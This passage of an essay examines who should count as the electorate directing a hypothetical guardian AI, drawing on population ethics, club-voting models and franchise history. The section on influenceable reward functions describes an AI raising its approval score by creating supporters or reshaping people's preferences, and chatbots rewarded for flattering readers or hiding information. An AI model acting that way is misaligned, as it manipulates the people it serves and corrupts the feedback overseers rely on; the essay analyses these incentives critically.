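Neither answer would give a guardian AI a usable electorate. The first would let merely possible people outvote the living, and the second would let the living ignore nearly everyone who came later. The first would also favour building new minds whenever they would enjoy their lives, so if the council proposed to build a million contented supporters, the angels representing those supporters would vote for it.

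Arrhenius presents these as results about an ideal, and he notes that one can take the theorem as a reason either to reject this form of representation or to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. He also points out that influence need not be a vote. Sometimes a veto might be appropriate, or only a right to join the discussion or make proposals. A representative with a right to be heard wouldn't need to know how many people she represented.

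### The Welsh commissioner

Wales has a representative of roughly this kind. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies, reviews how well they consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and makes recommendations. A public body that receives a recommendation must publish its response. It must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendation, unless it has a good reason not to or decides on another way to achieve the aim. The commissioner can't vote in the Welsh parliament or block a project.

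The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed building a relief road for the M4 motorway around Newport. A public inquiry recommended the road, but in 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it because of its cost and its effect on the environment. Her opposition may have influenced his decision, though he might have rejected the road anyway.

The office avoids much of the non-identity problem, because the commissioner doesn't need to know which individuals will live in Wales in 2100 to argue that they will need clean water. This approach works less well when a decision affects what kinds of beings will exist. If a council were deciding whether to create large numbers of digital minds, the futures with and without them might contain populations with opposite interests. A trustee for "future generations" would first have to decide which of those populations she represented.

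The people the commissioner represents also can't choose or dismiss her. Welsh ministers appoint her, and the government she is supposed to scrutinise funds her office. Such offices may not last. Israel's parliament established a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse about five years later. Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner in 2008, but a reform that took effect in 2012 merged the office into that of the general ombudsman.

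It is hard to find anyone better placed to make the appointment. Arrhenius discusses a proposal by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey to choose the trustee most likely to take correct account of the absent person's interests. They suggest that the whole electorate could fill this role but, as Arrhenius notes, they don't explain why. The electorate is also the group most likely to benefit from passing burdens on to its successors.

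A 20-year-old can't speak with much authority for someone born in 200 years, though young voters might still seem a better choice because they will live with the results for longer. Axel Gosseries, in another paper in Bowman's collection, examines whether older people's votes should count for less for this reason. He finds the case inconclusive, partly because the change could damage older people's self-respect. He also points out that if opinions change with age, the old may be a better guide to what today's young will want later.

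The guardian AI could appoint the trustee itself, but it would then be helping to choose who influences its own instructions. Every possible appointer has some conflict of interest, so it seems sensible to keep the trustee's powers modest. If the trustee can only demand public reasons and delay irreversible decisions, a biased trustee can do some harm but can't take control of the AI by claiming the support of people not yet born.

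### Manufacturing approval

A trustee has to guess what future people will want, but someone who can design minds can decide what they will want before creating them. Suppose 40 of 100 people approve of the council. Someone then builds 200 digital minds designed to approve of it, and the rules admit them as members. Approval rises from 40% to 80% (240 of 300), although none of the original 100 people have changed their opinion.

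This is engineered consent, agreement that someone obtains by creating or altering minds so that they will agree. If *a* out of *N* people approve, the number of supporters that would raise approval to a share *q* is (*qN* − *a*)/(1 − *q*). With 40 supporters out of 100, the formula gives these results:

| Target approval | New supporters needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| Two-thirds | 80 |
| 80% | 200 |
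| 95% | 1,100 |

One more supporter than the first row shows would give the council a majority. Limits on copying could keep these numbers down, but the more basic question is whether each new member's approval does anything to make the council legitimate.

Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect an AI's interests when someone has engineered that consent, even if the AI is as capable as a human adult. They add that market demand could also produce such consent. If employers prefer compliant workers, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself until the copies formed "an enormous exploited underclass". They therefore think we should try to avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation.

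They don't object to designing motivations in general. They think that minds able to judge their own creation should be likely to approve of it, and that we should prefer to create minds whose preferences don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population. That last point doesn't justify the council in building its 200 supporters, because 60 of the existing 100 people disapprove of the council, and minds built to keep it in power would conflict with most of the population. New minds can live peacefully with their neighbours without supporting whoever governs them.

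### Is it wrong to create willing servants?

Philosophers have mainly discussed engineered consent in relation to servants. Steve Petersen defends creating artificial persons who want to do the work we give them. Like Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, he points out that humans don't choose their first desires either. A robot that loves doing laundry gets what it wants when it does laundry. The non-identity problem also favours the maker here, since giving the robot other ambitions would arguably have produced a different robot, so it can't complain that it didn't get them.

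Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to designing servility into AIs with the same moral standing as humans. They think such an AI should appreciate its own value and be free to explore values other than those its designers gave it. In one of their examples, designers make a conscious probe eager to fly into the Sun on a fatal scientific mission. The probe consents enthusiastically, but only because the designers made it value its own life too little.

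In 2025, Adam Bales argued that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. A defender of Petersen can reply that parents also shape their children's values. But parents have limited control over the result, whereas a designer might choose a mind's values precisely and remove its ability to revise them. So the objection is stronger against designs that prevent a mind from changing its values than against those that only give it initial values.

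The council's legitimacy, however, depends on more than whether the new minds have been wronged. Even if Petersen is right that contented servants have no complaint against their maker, the 60 people who opposed the council would still have one, because they were a majority until the council's supporters created enough new members to outnumber them.

Approval is normally some evidence that an authority is good, because people are more likely to approve of a good authority than a bad one. Suppose that 90% of people who attend ordinary schools would approve of a good council and 60% would approve of a bad one. If they judge independently, each person's approval favours the hypothesis that the council is good by 90 to 60, or 1.5 to 1. A mind built to approve would approve of either council, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and its approval provides no evidence, even if 200 such minds approve.

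Consent can also bind the person who gives it, whatever it shows about the authority. But most consent theorists require that the person could have refused. A council's right to rule also seems circular if it comes from minds the council created to grant that right. Brilmayer's window washer similarly can't gain standing in the boardroom by bringing along his own directors.

The line isn't sharp, since schools in most states teach children to respect their constitution. The ratio is a rough way to compare such cases. An education that exposes pupils to critics of the council leaves some of them free to reject it, so the approval of the others still means something. As indoctrination becomes more effective, the ratio approaches 1 to 1, even if the pupils are biological humans with unaltered brains.

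If the 200 minds have interests, those interests still count, and the minds live under the council's rules like everyone else. Excluding them from every vote would punish them for what their makers did. It may be fairer to let them vote on ordinary questions but disregard their built-in approval when judging whether the council has a right to rule.

### When the AI has a reason to shape its constituency

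A guardian AI could have its own reason to manufacture approval. Suppose its developers train it to keep the council legitimate, and they measure legitimacy by the share of members who approve. The AI could raise its score by governing well, or by changing who the members are and what they think.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the simpler case of one person whose preferences an AI can influence. At each step, the person is in a cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, a rule that scores the AI's actions. If the person's preferences change, the developer has to choose which version of the person should score the actions. The main options are the person at the start, at each step, and at the end.

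In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects at first and scores the first exposure at −100, but once he has changed, he scores each further exposure at +100. If Bob's current self does the scoring at each step, three exposures total +100, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. If his final self scores every step, converting him gives a positive total even when the AI plans only one step ahead, because the original Bob's objection never counts. Carroll and colleagues describe scoring by final preferences as giving the AI "carte blanche" to influence people.

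They suggest that the model could be adapted to a group's collective preferences, but they don't model changes in its membership. Extending the model to cover such changes seems natural, because replacing a group's members is another way to change what the group prefers. This is why Moret rejected a rule of satisfying whoever exists after an action. For the guardian, building 200 supporters may be easier than persuading any of the 60 opponents.

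The AI cannot later change the first population's initial preferences, but scoring by them often produces the opposite problem, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If Bob were a conspiracy theorist at the start, the AI would keep him one, and would convert him back if he changed his mind. Similarly, a guardian that judged everything by the founders' preferences could have a reason to steer later generations back to the founders' opinions.

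But this method doesn't rule out all change. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry, which changes his preferences. It then keeps him there, even though he now scores each step at −10. A founding population could likewise want its descendants to settle a distant planet. The guardian might create the settlement and hold the settlers to the plan, even if they came to hate living there.

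Another possible remedy is to limit how far ahead the AI plans. Suppose the guardian's score each year is the percentage of members who approve. The guardian can leave approval at 40%, or spend ten years building the 200 supporters. During those ten years the project is so unpopular that nobody approves, but afterwards the original 40 supporters return and approval settles at 80%. Both plans total 800 over 20 years, but over a century the first totals 4,000 and the second 7,200. An AI that planned less than 20 years ahead would have no reason to build the supporters, whereas one that planned for a century would.

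Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of simple models in which the person can change only once, and permanently. If the change leads to a higher long-run average score than any plan that avoids it, an AI that scores by current preferences will have an incentive to cause it whenever it plans far enough ahead. Short planning horizons are risky too. A recommendation system that considers only the next click may favour clickbait, even though doing so would lose the user's trust later. A guardian that considered only next week's approval might hide bad news.

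The AI could also judge its actions by the preferences people would have had if it had done nothing. This avoids rewarding it directly for creating supporters, but the comparison is strange for a guardian. Without its protection, a pandemic might have killed everyone, leaving no preferences to consult. Even if people had survived, nobody could confidently say what they would have wanted after three centuries without the guardian.

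Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious standard, under which the AI may act only if every version of the person that it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as inaction. They admit that this may permit no action. Bob's two possible selves disagree, so the AI has to do nothing. The standard would be even more restrictive for a guardian that could create new minds. The possible populations would include ones made up of fanatics who opposed any protection, and those fanatics would have a veto even if nobody had built them or ever intended to.

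These deliberately simple examples show that such incentives can arise, but not how often they will. Carroll and colleagues do, however, see a related problem in a common method of training chatbots, in which people compare a model's answers after reading them. The method resembles scoring by final preferences, and it can reward a model for flattering its readers or hiding information from them.

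Developers could reduce the guardian's incentive by not rewarding it for approval. The council would need its members' approval before giving certain orders, but the AI would gain nothing from a favourable vote. The council would keep its own incentive, however, and could still order the AI to create supporters if it was about to lose a vote.

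## How each decision about membership shapes the next one

A council can change who controls the guardian AI by admitting a group that already exists, without building new minds. Under a chain of succession, the newcomers then vote on later applications. The founders may therefore control only the first decision about membership.

Suppose 100 founders can admit two groups, D and E. D has 50 members and E has 200. All of D's members want E admitted. Thirty founders want both groups, 30 want D only, and 40 want neither. If the founders consider only the current vote, they admit D by 60 to 40. The new body of 150 then votes on E. The 50 members of D vote with the 30 founders who want both groups, and E joins by 80 to 70. The founders are now 29% of a body of 350.

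Suppose the D-only founders foresee this and would rather admit nobody than admit both groups. They vote against admitting D, and the proposal loses by 70 to 30, even though 60 founders prefer D alone to no change. Presumably 70 founders also prefer D alone to both groups. A majority of founders would therefore choose D alone over either alternative, but they can't get it, because D's members, once admitted, would help decide whether to admit the other group.

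The result depends on D's size. If D had 40 members, the vote on E would tie at 70 to 70 and E would stay out, so the founders could safely admit D.

Whether founders admit a group also depends on how much they care about the future. Suppose a D-only founder gains 1 point for each year with D alone, loses 2 points for each year with both groups, and gives each year a weight of *δ* relative to the year before. If E joins *T* years after D, she benefits from admitting D only if *δ*^*T* is below 1/3. With *δ* = 0.97, E must join at least 37 years after D. With *δ* = 0.997, which might suit someone who expects to live for centuries, the delay must be about ten times as long. Long-lived founders could therefore be much more reluctant to admit anyone.

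### Admitting enemies and holding back friends

The economics paper *Voting for Voters* (Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, 1998) models this kind of problem in a society that has a fixed set of founders and candidates and lasts for a known number of periods. At the start of each period, every current member votes for as many candidates as they like, and one vote is enough to admit someone. Nobody resigns or is expelled. In the simplest version, a member gains 1 point for each period spent with a friend and loses slightly more than 1 for each period spent with an enemy. Everyone knows who likes whom.

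If there were only one period, members could simply vote for their friends. With more periods, a member may do better by keeping friends out for a while, or even by voting for an enemy.

In one example, the society lasts four periods and has a single founder with five friends. Each friend has one friend of their own, whom the founder dislikes. These five newcomers like only Tom, Tom likes only Una, and Una likes nobody. If the founder admits just the five friends, they bring in the newcomers in period 2. They can do this safely because the newcomers will keep Tom out until the last period, knowing that he would otherwise bring in Una. The founder ends up with about 4 points.

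The founder does better by admitting Una at the start, along with the five friends. With Una already a member, the newcomers would have no reason to keep Tom waiting. The founder's friends dislike Tom, so they now keep the newcomers out until the last period, when it is too late for the newcomers to vote for him. The founder has to put up with Una throughout, but scores about 11 points.

Barberà and colleagues also describe how one admission can set off others. In their example, three founders can admit members over two periods. One founder gains by admitting his four friends at once, although they will bring in three of his enemies. Since those enemies are coming anyway, a second founder no longer has much reason to keep her own friends out, and then the third doesn't either. The founders finish with −2, −10 and −14 points. If all three had waited until the last period, they would have scored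 1, −3 and −5.

The founders could enforce an agreement to wait by threatening to admit every remaining candidate if anyone broke it. Barberà and colleagues doubt that such threats are usually credible, because carrying them out could wreck the society. They also point out that members can usually find as many common enemies as they need. This would be especially easy for anyone able to copy digital minds.

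These examples rely on one member's vote being enough to admit someone, and on a known final period, when members can admit friends without worrying about what the friends will do next. A guardian's council would probably have neither. But the D and E example shows that foresight can also change the result under majority voting with no final date.

### When a body stays small out of fear

In *Dynamic voting in clubs*, Roberts (2015) studies majority voting in a model he first circulated in 1999. Potential members stand in a fixed queue, and a club of size *x* consists of the first *x* people in it. In each period, the current members vote on the club's size for the next period, and the members of that new club then vote on the size after that.

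The main assumption is that people further back in the queue gain more from a larger club. If *u*(*x*, *i*) is what person *i* gets from one period in a club of size *x*, then for any two sizes *x* > *x*′, the difference *u*(*x*, *i*) − *u*(*x*′, *i*) increases with *i*. Roberts suggests that the European Union's eastward expansion might fit this assumption, because countries further east would join later and be keener on continuing the expansion eastward.

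Under this assumption, majority voting gives the same result as letting the median member, the one in the middle of the club's part of the queue, choose the next size. The median member changes when the club's size changes. Roberts proves that the club either only grows or only shrinks until it stops, so it never cycles between sizes.

A club may settle at a size that its median member dislikes. Suppose a club has 13 members and its median member would prefer 12, but a club of 12 would cut itself to 10 and stay there. Suppose also that her loss in each period is the square of the difference between the club's size and 12. If the club stays at 13, she loses 1 point per period. If she cuts it to 12, she loses nothing for one period, then 4 points in every later period. She keeps the club at 13 unless she gives each period less than a quarter of the weight of the one before.

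The founders who block D are in the same position. Suppose the founders are ordered from those who want neither group to those who want both, with D and E placed after them. The median founder wants only D, but once D joins and the body has 150 members, the median member wants both groups. The body stays at 100 because the median founder, who would prefer 150, fears that admitting D would lead to 350.

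Roberts finds that this kind of stability is fragile. If an unexpected shock removes whatever kept the club's size fixed, the size moves in the direction the median member wanted all along. The effect could be large for a guardian AI. In a club whose members share the cost of something that benefits them all, such as protection from pandemics, the median member always gains from having more people to share the cost, so only fear of later decisions stops the club from admitting everyone. A founding body could remain closed for decades and then expand quickly once a shock removed that fear.

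Clubs can also shrink. Roberts considers groups such as trade unions, in which each member may earn more when the group is smaller. If losing membership would not harm her too much, the median member of a club of 100 votes to cut it to 50, which keeps her in for one period. The median member of the remaining 50 may then vote to cut it to 25, which excludes the first voter. Similarly, someone who votes to expel others from a council's constituency could be creating a majority that later expels her.

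The model works less well when people don't fit into a single queue. A settler on Mars might welcome more settlers but oppose admitting digital minds, while a digital mind might want the reverse. Roberts's proof that clubs never cycle wouldn't apply to a population that included both.

*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2012) develops a more general model. The players can be any finite set of individuals or groups. A "state" specifies what each player receives and which coalitions are strong enough to change the arrangement. In each period, players vote on proposals to move to another state, and a move goes ahead if a winning coalition supports it. If the players are patient and their preferences don't form cycles, a state is stable when no winning coalition within it prefers another stable state.

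This lets us solve the D and E example by working backwards:

- The body of 350 is stable if E's 200 members, who are a majority, are content with it.
- The body of 150 isn't stable, because 80 of its members prefer the body of 350.
- The original body of 100 is stable. Only 30 founders prefer the body of 350, and the body of 150 isn't a lasting option.

In one of their examples, the ruling elite of an absolute monarchy and the middle class would both do better under a constitutional monarchy. But the middle class would then have enough power to introduce democracy, which the elite likes least. Because the elite foresees this, it keeps the absolute monarchy, leaving both groups worse off than they would be under a constitutional one.

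### Why members give power away

Elites have often extended the vote even though admitting newcomers is risky for them. As an explanation, Jack and Lagunoff (2003) propose in *Dynamic Enfranchisement* that voters give up some power to change how people without the vote behave.

In their model, a fixed number of citizens are ordered by something such as wealth. In each period, every citizen makes private choices, such as how hard to work or whether to join a revolt. The median voter sets a policy, such as a tax rate, and decides who can vote in the next period. All these choices affect the conditions everyone faces next, such as the society's wealth or the chance of an uprising.

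The main result is that voters extend the franchise if, and only if, this changes other citizens' private choices in ways that benefit the current median voter on balance. A promise of better policies wouldn't have the same effect, because the voters could break it later. Once poorer citizens have the vote, they can protect the policies themselves, so they have more reason to work and less reason to revolt. The median voter extends the franchise until the benefit of admitting slightly more people no longer outweighs the drawbacks, which include the policies that the new median voter would choose and any further extensions that would follow. The extension is often partial, and a different median voter then faces a similar decision.

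The result depends on citizens keeping the same order of preferences, and on voters having the power to extend the franchise but not withdraw it. Like Yudkowsky's argument from the ability to withdraw support, it gives members no reason to admit beings that can't offer or withhold anything. If a guardian AI could prevent any strike or uprising, even capable outsiders would lose most of their bargaining power. An AI that protected everyone from violence might therefore also relieve a small electorate of pressure to expand.

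### What happened when elites extended the vote

Jack and Lagunoff designed their model to cover two rival explanations of historical reforms. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. The threat of revolt rises and falls, and when it is high, the elite can offer to redistribute wealth. But the poor know that the offer won't last once the threat has passed. Giving them the vote makes the promise believable.

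Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico's *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) looks instead at conflict within the elite. When few people can vote, politicians can win elections by doing favours for small groups. In a larger electorate, favours win fewer votes for the same money, so politicians compete by offering public goods such as clean water. Most existing voters may prefer this kind of politics and may extend the franchise to get it, even if nobody is threatening them.

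Some British evidence supports each explanation. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) studied the Swing riots, a wave of rural unrest in 1830 and 1831. English constituencies with more riots nearby were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831, and Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the next year. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account. Lizzeri and Persico point to the growth of local spending on public health during the nineteenth century, although much of that spending came decades after 1832.

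Neither motive by itself explains the pace of reform. According to Jack and Lagunoff, about 2% of the British population had the vote in 1830, 3.5% after the reform of 1832, 7.7% after that of 1867 and 15% after that of 1884. Parliament gave the vote to all men over 21 and to women over 30 in 1918, and to all women over 21 in 1928. Models with repeated partial decisions can produce a sequence like this, but Acemoglu and Robinson's model doesn't, because in it the elite makes a single decision to give everyone the vote.

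The reformers of 1832 do not seem to have wanted the later steps. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that he opposed universal suffrage and meant to end hopes for it. Lord John Russell, who introduced the bill in the House of Commons, earned the nickname "Finality Jack" by calling the settlement final, but later proposed further reforms himself. The reformers may have been short-sighted, like the founders who admit D, or they may have expected later steps to take a long time. The next major extension came 35 years later, when many of the voters of 1832 were dead. People who expected that delay could reasonably have accepted the first step even if they disliked where it would lead. Long-lived members of a council's constituency would have less reason to do so, because the later steps would affect them too.

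*Information Aggregation, Growth, and Franchise Extension* offers another explanation. In its model, a larger electorate makes more correct decisions, which raises output, but more people share the gains. The paper applies the model to votes for women, among other cases, which are harder to explain by fear of revolution. The wish for better decisions would favour admitting digital minds with independent judgement, but not 41 fresh copies of one mind, since they would probably all make the same mistakes.

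Extensions of the vote have sometimes been reversed. Alexis de Tocqueville, whom Jack and Lagunoff quote, thought it an invariable rule that each extension strengthens the demand for another, but he was writing about the United States in the 1830s, when some states were taking the vote away from free Black men. The political scientist David Bateman lists several other reversals. Black men in the South lost the vote in the decades after Reconstruction, having exercised it for about thirty years. Many noncitizen immigrants lost it in the early twentieth century, and women lost it in New Jersey in 1807 and in Utah in 1887.

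These cases count against the assumption, made by both Barberà and colleagues and Jack and Lagunoff, that voters never withdraw the franchise. They also weaken the argument that the vote is a reliable promise. It is reliable only if the newcomers can defend it, and Black voters in the South faced violence and fraud as well as hostile laws. An AI that obeyed the council after each lawful change might enforce such a reversal.

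### Does the right to rule survive each step?

Suppose the short-sighted founders have admitted D, and the enlarged body has then admitted E. Seventy of the 100 founders would rather have admitted nobody. Does the new body of 350 still have the founders' right to direct the guardian AI?

According to the argument from lawful continuity, it does:

1. The founders had the right to direct the AI, including the right to admit new members by majority vote.
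2. They admitted D by majority vote, so D's members gained the same voting rights as the founders.
3. The enlarged body admitted E under the same rule.
4. The right therefore passed intact to the body of 350, since nobody broke the rule at any step.

A supporter can add that the founders lost a vote, as members of any democratic body sometimes do, and that they would not really have shared authority with D if they had kept the power to cancel results they disliked.

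But a series of lawful steps can produce a population very different from the original one. Suppose only E wants to admit another group, F, which has 700 members. E's 200 members outvote the other 150 and admit F. The founders are now less than 10% of a body of 1,050, and all of them voted against admitting F. If lawful continuity is enough, this body has the same right to direct the AI as the founders had at the start.

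The founders' complaint is stronger if they didn't know what they were agreeing to. If D's members hid their plan to admit E, the D-only founders could say that D obtained their votes by deception, but if D stated the plan openly, those founders took a known risk. Barberà and colleagues rule out this kind of deception by assuming that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, though real voters could easily face it.

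A more basic problem with relying on lawful continuity is that the founders would also act lawfully if they foresaw the result and kept D out. Continuity would then support their rule over 250 outsiders just as well as it supports the enlarged body.

The main alternative is to ask whether an authority can justify itself to the people now under it. On this view, the body of 350 has a good claim, because 280 of its members, or 80%, wanted both groups to join. The majority should respect the interests of the other 70, but having arrived first gives those 70 no special right to rule. If the founders keep both groups out, their claim is much weaker, because they need to justify their power to 250 people who have no vote.

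However, a test based only on present support can miss how the rulers gained that support, for example through annexation or engineered consent. Lawful continuity gives some protection against this because it requires the AI to check how the present body got its power.

In *The Time of Popular Sovereignty* (2011), the political theorist Paulina Ochoa Espejo argues that a people is a process, an unfolding series of events in which individuals create, govern and change the institutions that rule them. Many theories instead treat the people as a set of individuals who could, at least in principle, authorise their institutions at some moment, but as Hume noticed, that set never stops changing. On Ochoa Espejo's account, the 100 founders and the later body of 350 can be the same people at different stages. The founders don't own the process because they took part early, and E's members wouldn't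 own it either once they had a majority.

This explains how a people can survive a complete change of membership. It is less useful for judging particular changes, because a people can stay the same while a usurper governs them. A guardian AI would still need a standard for which events gave the council a right to the AI's obedience.

Neither lawful continuity nor present justification seems sufficient alone. An AI can check continuity more easily, and can use it to identify one body among several that all claim to be acceptable. Justification to present subjects is a reason to think that this body deserves authority. In the D and E example, both criteria support the body of 350, so the founders' regret isn't a good reason for the AI to obey them again.

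They conflict if the founders keep D and E out. The AI would have no lawful instruction to count the votes of the other 250 people, and if it counted them anyway, it would be choosing its own principal. But it wouldn't have to treat the founders' authority as complete. It could follow their orders to protect everyone from catastrophes while refusing to help them stop the outsiders from organising peacefully to demand a vote.

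## How factions gain by adding, excluding or speaking for members

A faction could also change the constituency deliberately. If the guardian AI obeys any council with enough support, a faction that can't persuade a majority may still get the orders it wants by changing who counts, who casts the votes, or when the vote takes place.

In the 30-year case, 80 of the 200 persons support inspections without notice. Suppose the other 120 oppose them. A faction that wants the inspections could bring in new supporters, remove opponents, or take over opponents' votes while leaving the membership as it is. The number of people it would need depends on the voting threshold:

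| Method | More than half | At least two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Add supporters | 41 | 160 |
| Remove opponents | 41 | 80 |
| Take over opponents' votes | 21 | 54 |

The formula for engineered supporters gives the number of additions. If *a* of *N* members are in favour, reaching a share *q* requires removing (*qN* − *a*)/*q* opponents or capturing *qN* − *a* votes. Capturing votes always takes the fewest people. Constitutions often use high thresholds to protect minorities, but a high threshold also makes removing opponents more attractive than adding supporters. If the inspections needed 90% support, the faction would have to add nine supporters to match the effect of removing one opponent.

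### Adding loyal members

In 1854, Congress opened Kansas to settlement and left its residents to decide whether to allow slavery. A census early the next year counted 8,601 residents, of whom 2,905 could vote. On 30 March 1855, they were supposed to elect their first legislature, and officials recorded 6,307 votes. Cutler, in *History of the State of Kansas*, reproduces the figures of a congressional committee that investigated the election. It classed 1,410 votes as legal and 4,908 as illegal, which is 11 more than the recorded total but close enough to show the scale of the fraud. Pro-slavery candidates received 5,427 votes and their free-state opponents 791. (Cutler prints the pro-slavery total as 3,427, but his precinct figures add up to 5,427.)

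Most of the illegal voters came from Missouri, the slave state next door. Secret societies called Blue Lodges organised them into armed companies, which crossed the border with tents and provisions. About 1,000 men camped near Lawrence, where the census had counted 369 voters. Their leaders had more men than they needed there, so they sent several companies of 150 to 200 to nearby precincts. At Marysville, where the census had counted 24 voters, all 328 votes went to the pro-slavery side.

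The governor's rules required voters to swear that they lived in Kansas. Cutler reports that Samuel Young, who led the Missourians at Lawrence, swore that he was a resident but told an election judge that whether he meant to stay was none of the judge's business. Young then announced that all his men would swear the same. One of the original judges had already stayed away after threats of hanging, and his replacement held that a man could vote after an hour in the territory. At Bloomington, armed men gave the judges five minutes to resign or die.

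Some of the Missourians said they were only offsetting the votes of people a Northern emigrant society had sent to make Kansas a free state. Both groups did travel to Kansas partly to influence its future. But settlers have to live under the laws they vote for, while most of the Missourians went home within a day. Civil War on the Western Border's *The Contested Election of 1855* notes that before anyone cast a ballot, the two sides were already fighting over who was eligible to vote.

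The governor ordered new elections in some districts, but the legislature seated the original pro-slavery winners. Its opponents called it the "Bogus Legislature" and formed a rival government. Threats had kept many residents from voting, but if nearly all the free-state votes came from residents, those votes still made up more than half of the legal total. A guardian AI that relied on the official returns would have recognised a legislature that most legal voters had probably rejected.

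In 1984, a religious commune in Oregon tried a more lawful version of the same method. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had built the town of Rajneeshpuram in Wasco County, which had about 20,000 residents. They had already won control of the tiny neighbouring town of Antelope by moving in enough voters. Two of the three seats on the county's governing body were up for election that November, and Oregon let people vote after 20 days' residence. The commune bused in several thousand homeless people from cities across the country, offering them food and shelter.

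Members of the commune also tried to reduce the opposing vote. They contaminated restaurant salad bars in the county seat with *Salmonella*, as a trial for making voters too ill to vote. The contamination made 751 people ill. Meanwhile, the county clerk suspended normal registration and required new applicants to attend hearings on whether they meant to live in the county. The commune gave up trying to win the election, after feeding and housing thousands of people for little political gain. But the clerk's rule also made voting harder for people who had moved to the county for ordinary reasons.

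To add digital minds as members, a faction would need computers instead of buses. The homeless recruits could have accepted the food and then voted against the commune. A faction that engineered its new members' consent might remove that risk.

### Excluding opponents

A faction can exclude a whole class of possible members before any of them exist. Since 2022, several US states have considered or passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems. Idaho's 2022 law also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law bars public bodies from granting personhood to AI and to other things such as bodies of water, the weather and astronomical objects.

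Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company officers. Missouri legislators proposed a similar bill the same year. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026, which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI, states that AI systems should not receive legal personhood and that nobody should design them to deserve it.

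Legal personhood is different from the right to vote. Companies and children are legal persons but can't vote in public elections. But without personhood, a digital mind generally couldn't own property, make a contract or ask a court to review its exclusion.

Such laws could also change whom a guardian AI obeys. Suppose its developers define the constituency as "all living persons" and leave the definition of "person" to the law. A ban on AI personhood would remove the 90 digital minds from the 30-year case, and support for the inspections would rise from 40% to 55%. People who wanted the inspections would therefore have a reason to support the ban, and opponents would have a reason to support admitting digital minds, whatever either group believed about whether those minds were conscious.

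Supporters of a ban can argue that, after admission, a company might blame an AI "person" with no assets for harm the company itself had caused. It could also create AI persons to exploit their rights to vote, donate to campaigns or own land. Yudkowsky's worry about wrongful inclusion also applies. If the 90 digital minds had already joined, the 110 humans couldn't expel them by a two-thirds vote even if every human agreed.

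Opponents can answer, as Moret did, that excluded minds would depend on the goodwill of those who left them out. A legislature that declares AI systems nonsentient answers a factual question by majority vote, and later evidence would not change the declaration until members chose to act on it. Lawmakers can deal with most of the hazards more directly, for example by making companies liable for what their systems do.

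The Declaration's demand about design would avoid much of this dispute, because nobody is excluded if no qualifying mind exists. Developers may also be able to meet it for the unfeeling persons that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe, since Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect such persons to exist only if developers deliberately choose to make them. But once a company had built a qualifying mind, on purpose or by accident, it would have to admit a mistake in order to admit that the mind qualified.

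Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that developers could preserve copies of early AI systems that society has to restrict for safety, and compensate them once the danger has passed. This seems easier to justify than permanent exclusion, but it relies on future voters keeping a promise to minds that can't enforce it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the franchise, elites faced the same problem with their promises to the poor.

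Factions can also exclude people without changing the law. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker could hack or replace a population of digital minds and leave the hardware intact. In the 30-year case, someone who replaced 21 digital opponents with loyal copies under the same names would win the vote 101 to 99. The constituency would still have 200 members, so an AI that checked only the total would not detect the replacements.

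### Casting the votes of silent members

The US Constitution of 1787 gave slaveholders political power on behalf of the people they enslaved. Each state's seats in the House of Representatives depended on its free population plus three-fifths of its enslaved population. Enslaved people couldn't vote, so other people chose the representatives who filled the extra seats.

At the first census, in 1790, New Hampshire and South Carolina each had about 142,000 free residents, but South Carolina also had about 107,000 enslaved people. The three-fifths rule added about 64,000 to South Carolina's total, and it received six House seats to New Hampshire's four.

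In the debate over House seats, slaveholders wanted to count enslaved people in full, and many of their opponents didn't want to count them at all. A fraction higher than three-fifths would have given slaveholders more power without giving enslaved people any more say. It is therefore misleading to read the fraction, as people often do, as a statement that an enslaved person was worth three-fifths of a free one.

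The rule also affected presidential elections, because each state's electoral votes depended partly on its House seats. In 1800, Thomas Jefferson beat John Adams 73 electoral votes to 65. The historian Garry Wills estimates that at least 12 of Jefferson's votes came from the three-fifths rule, and without them Adams would have won 65 to 61.

Abolition initially increased the South's advantage, since the census now counted the freed population in full. When Southern states later prevented most Black citizens from voting, they kept the seats they had gained by counting them. The Fourteenth Amendment provided for cutting such states' representation, but Congress never did so.

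A digital population could produce an even larger distortion. Suppose the council gives each district one seat for every ten persons but lets only humans vote. One district contains ten humans and all 90 digital minds, so it has 100 of the 200 persons and receives ten of the 20 seats. Its ten humans would choose half of the council that directs the guardian AI, and the other 100 humans would choose the other half. The ten would gain more influence by attracting another data centre to their district than by persuading their neighbours.

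A formal right to vote would not fully protect the minds in the data centre. Their owner could offer to submit ballots for those that were busy or dormant, or could control the information the minds received. The usual sign of abuse is a complaint from the person misrepresented, but dormant minds, like people not yet born, can't complain.

### How 1% could outweigh everyone else

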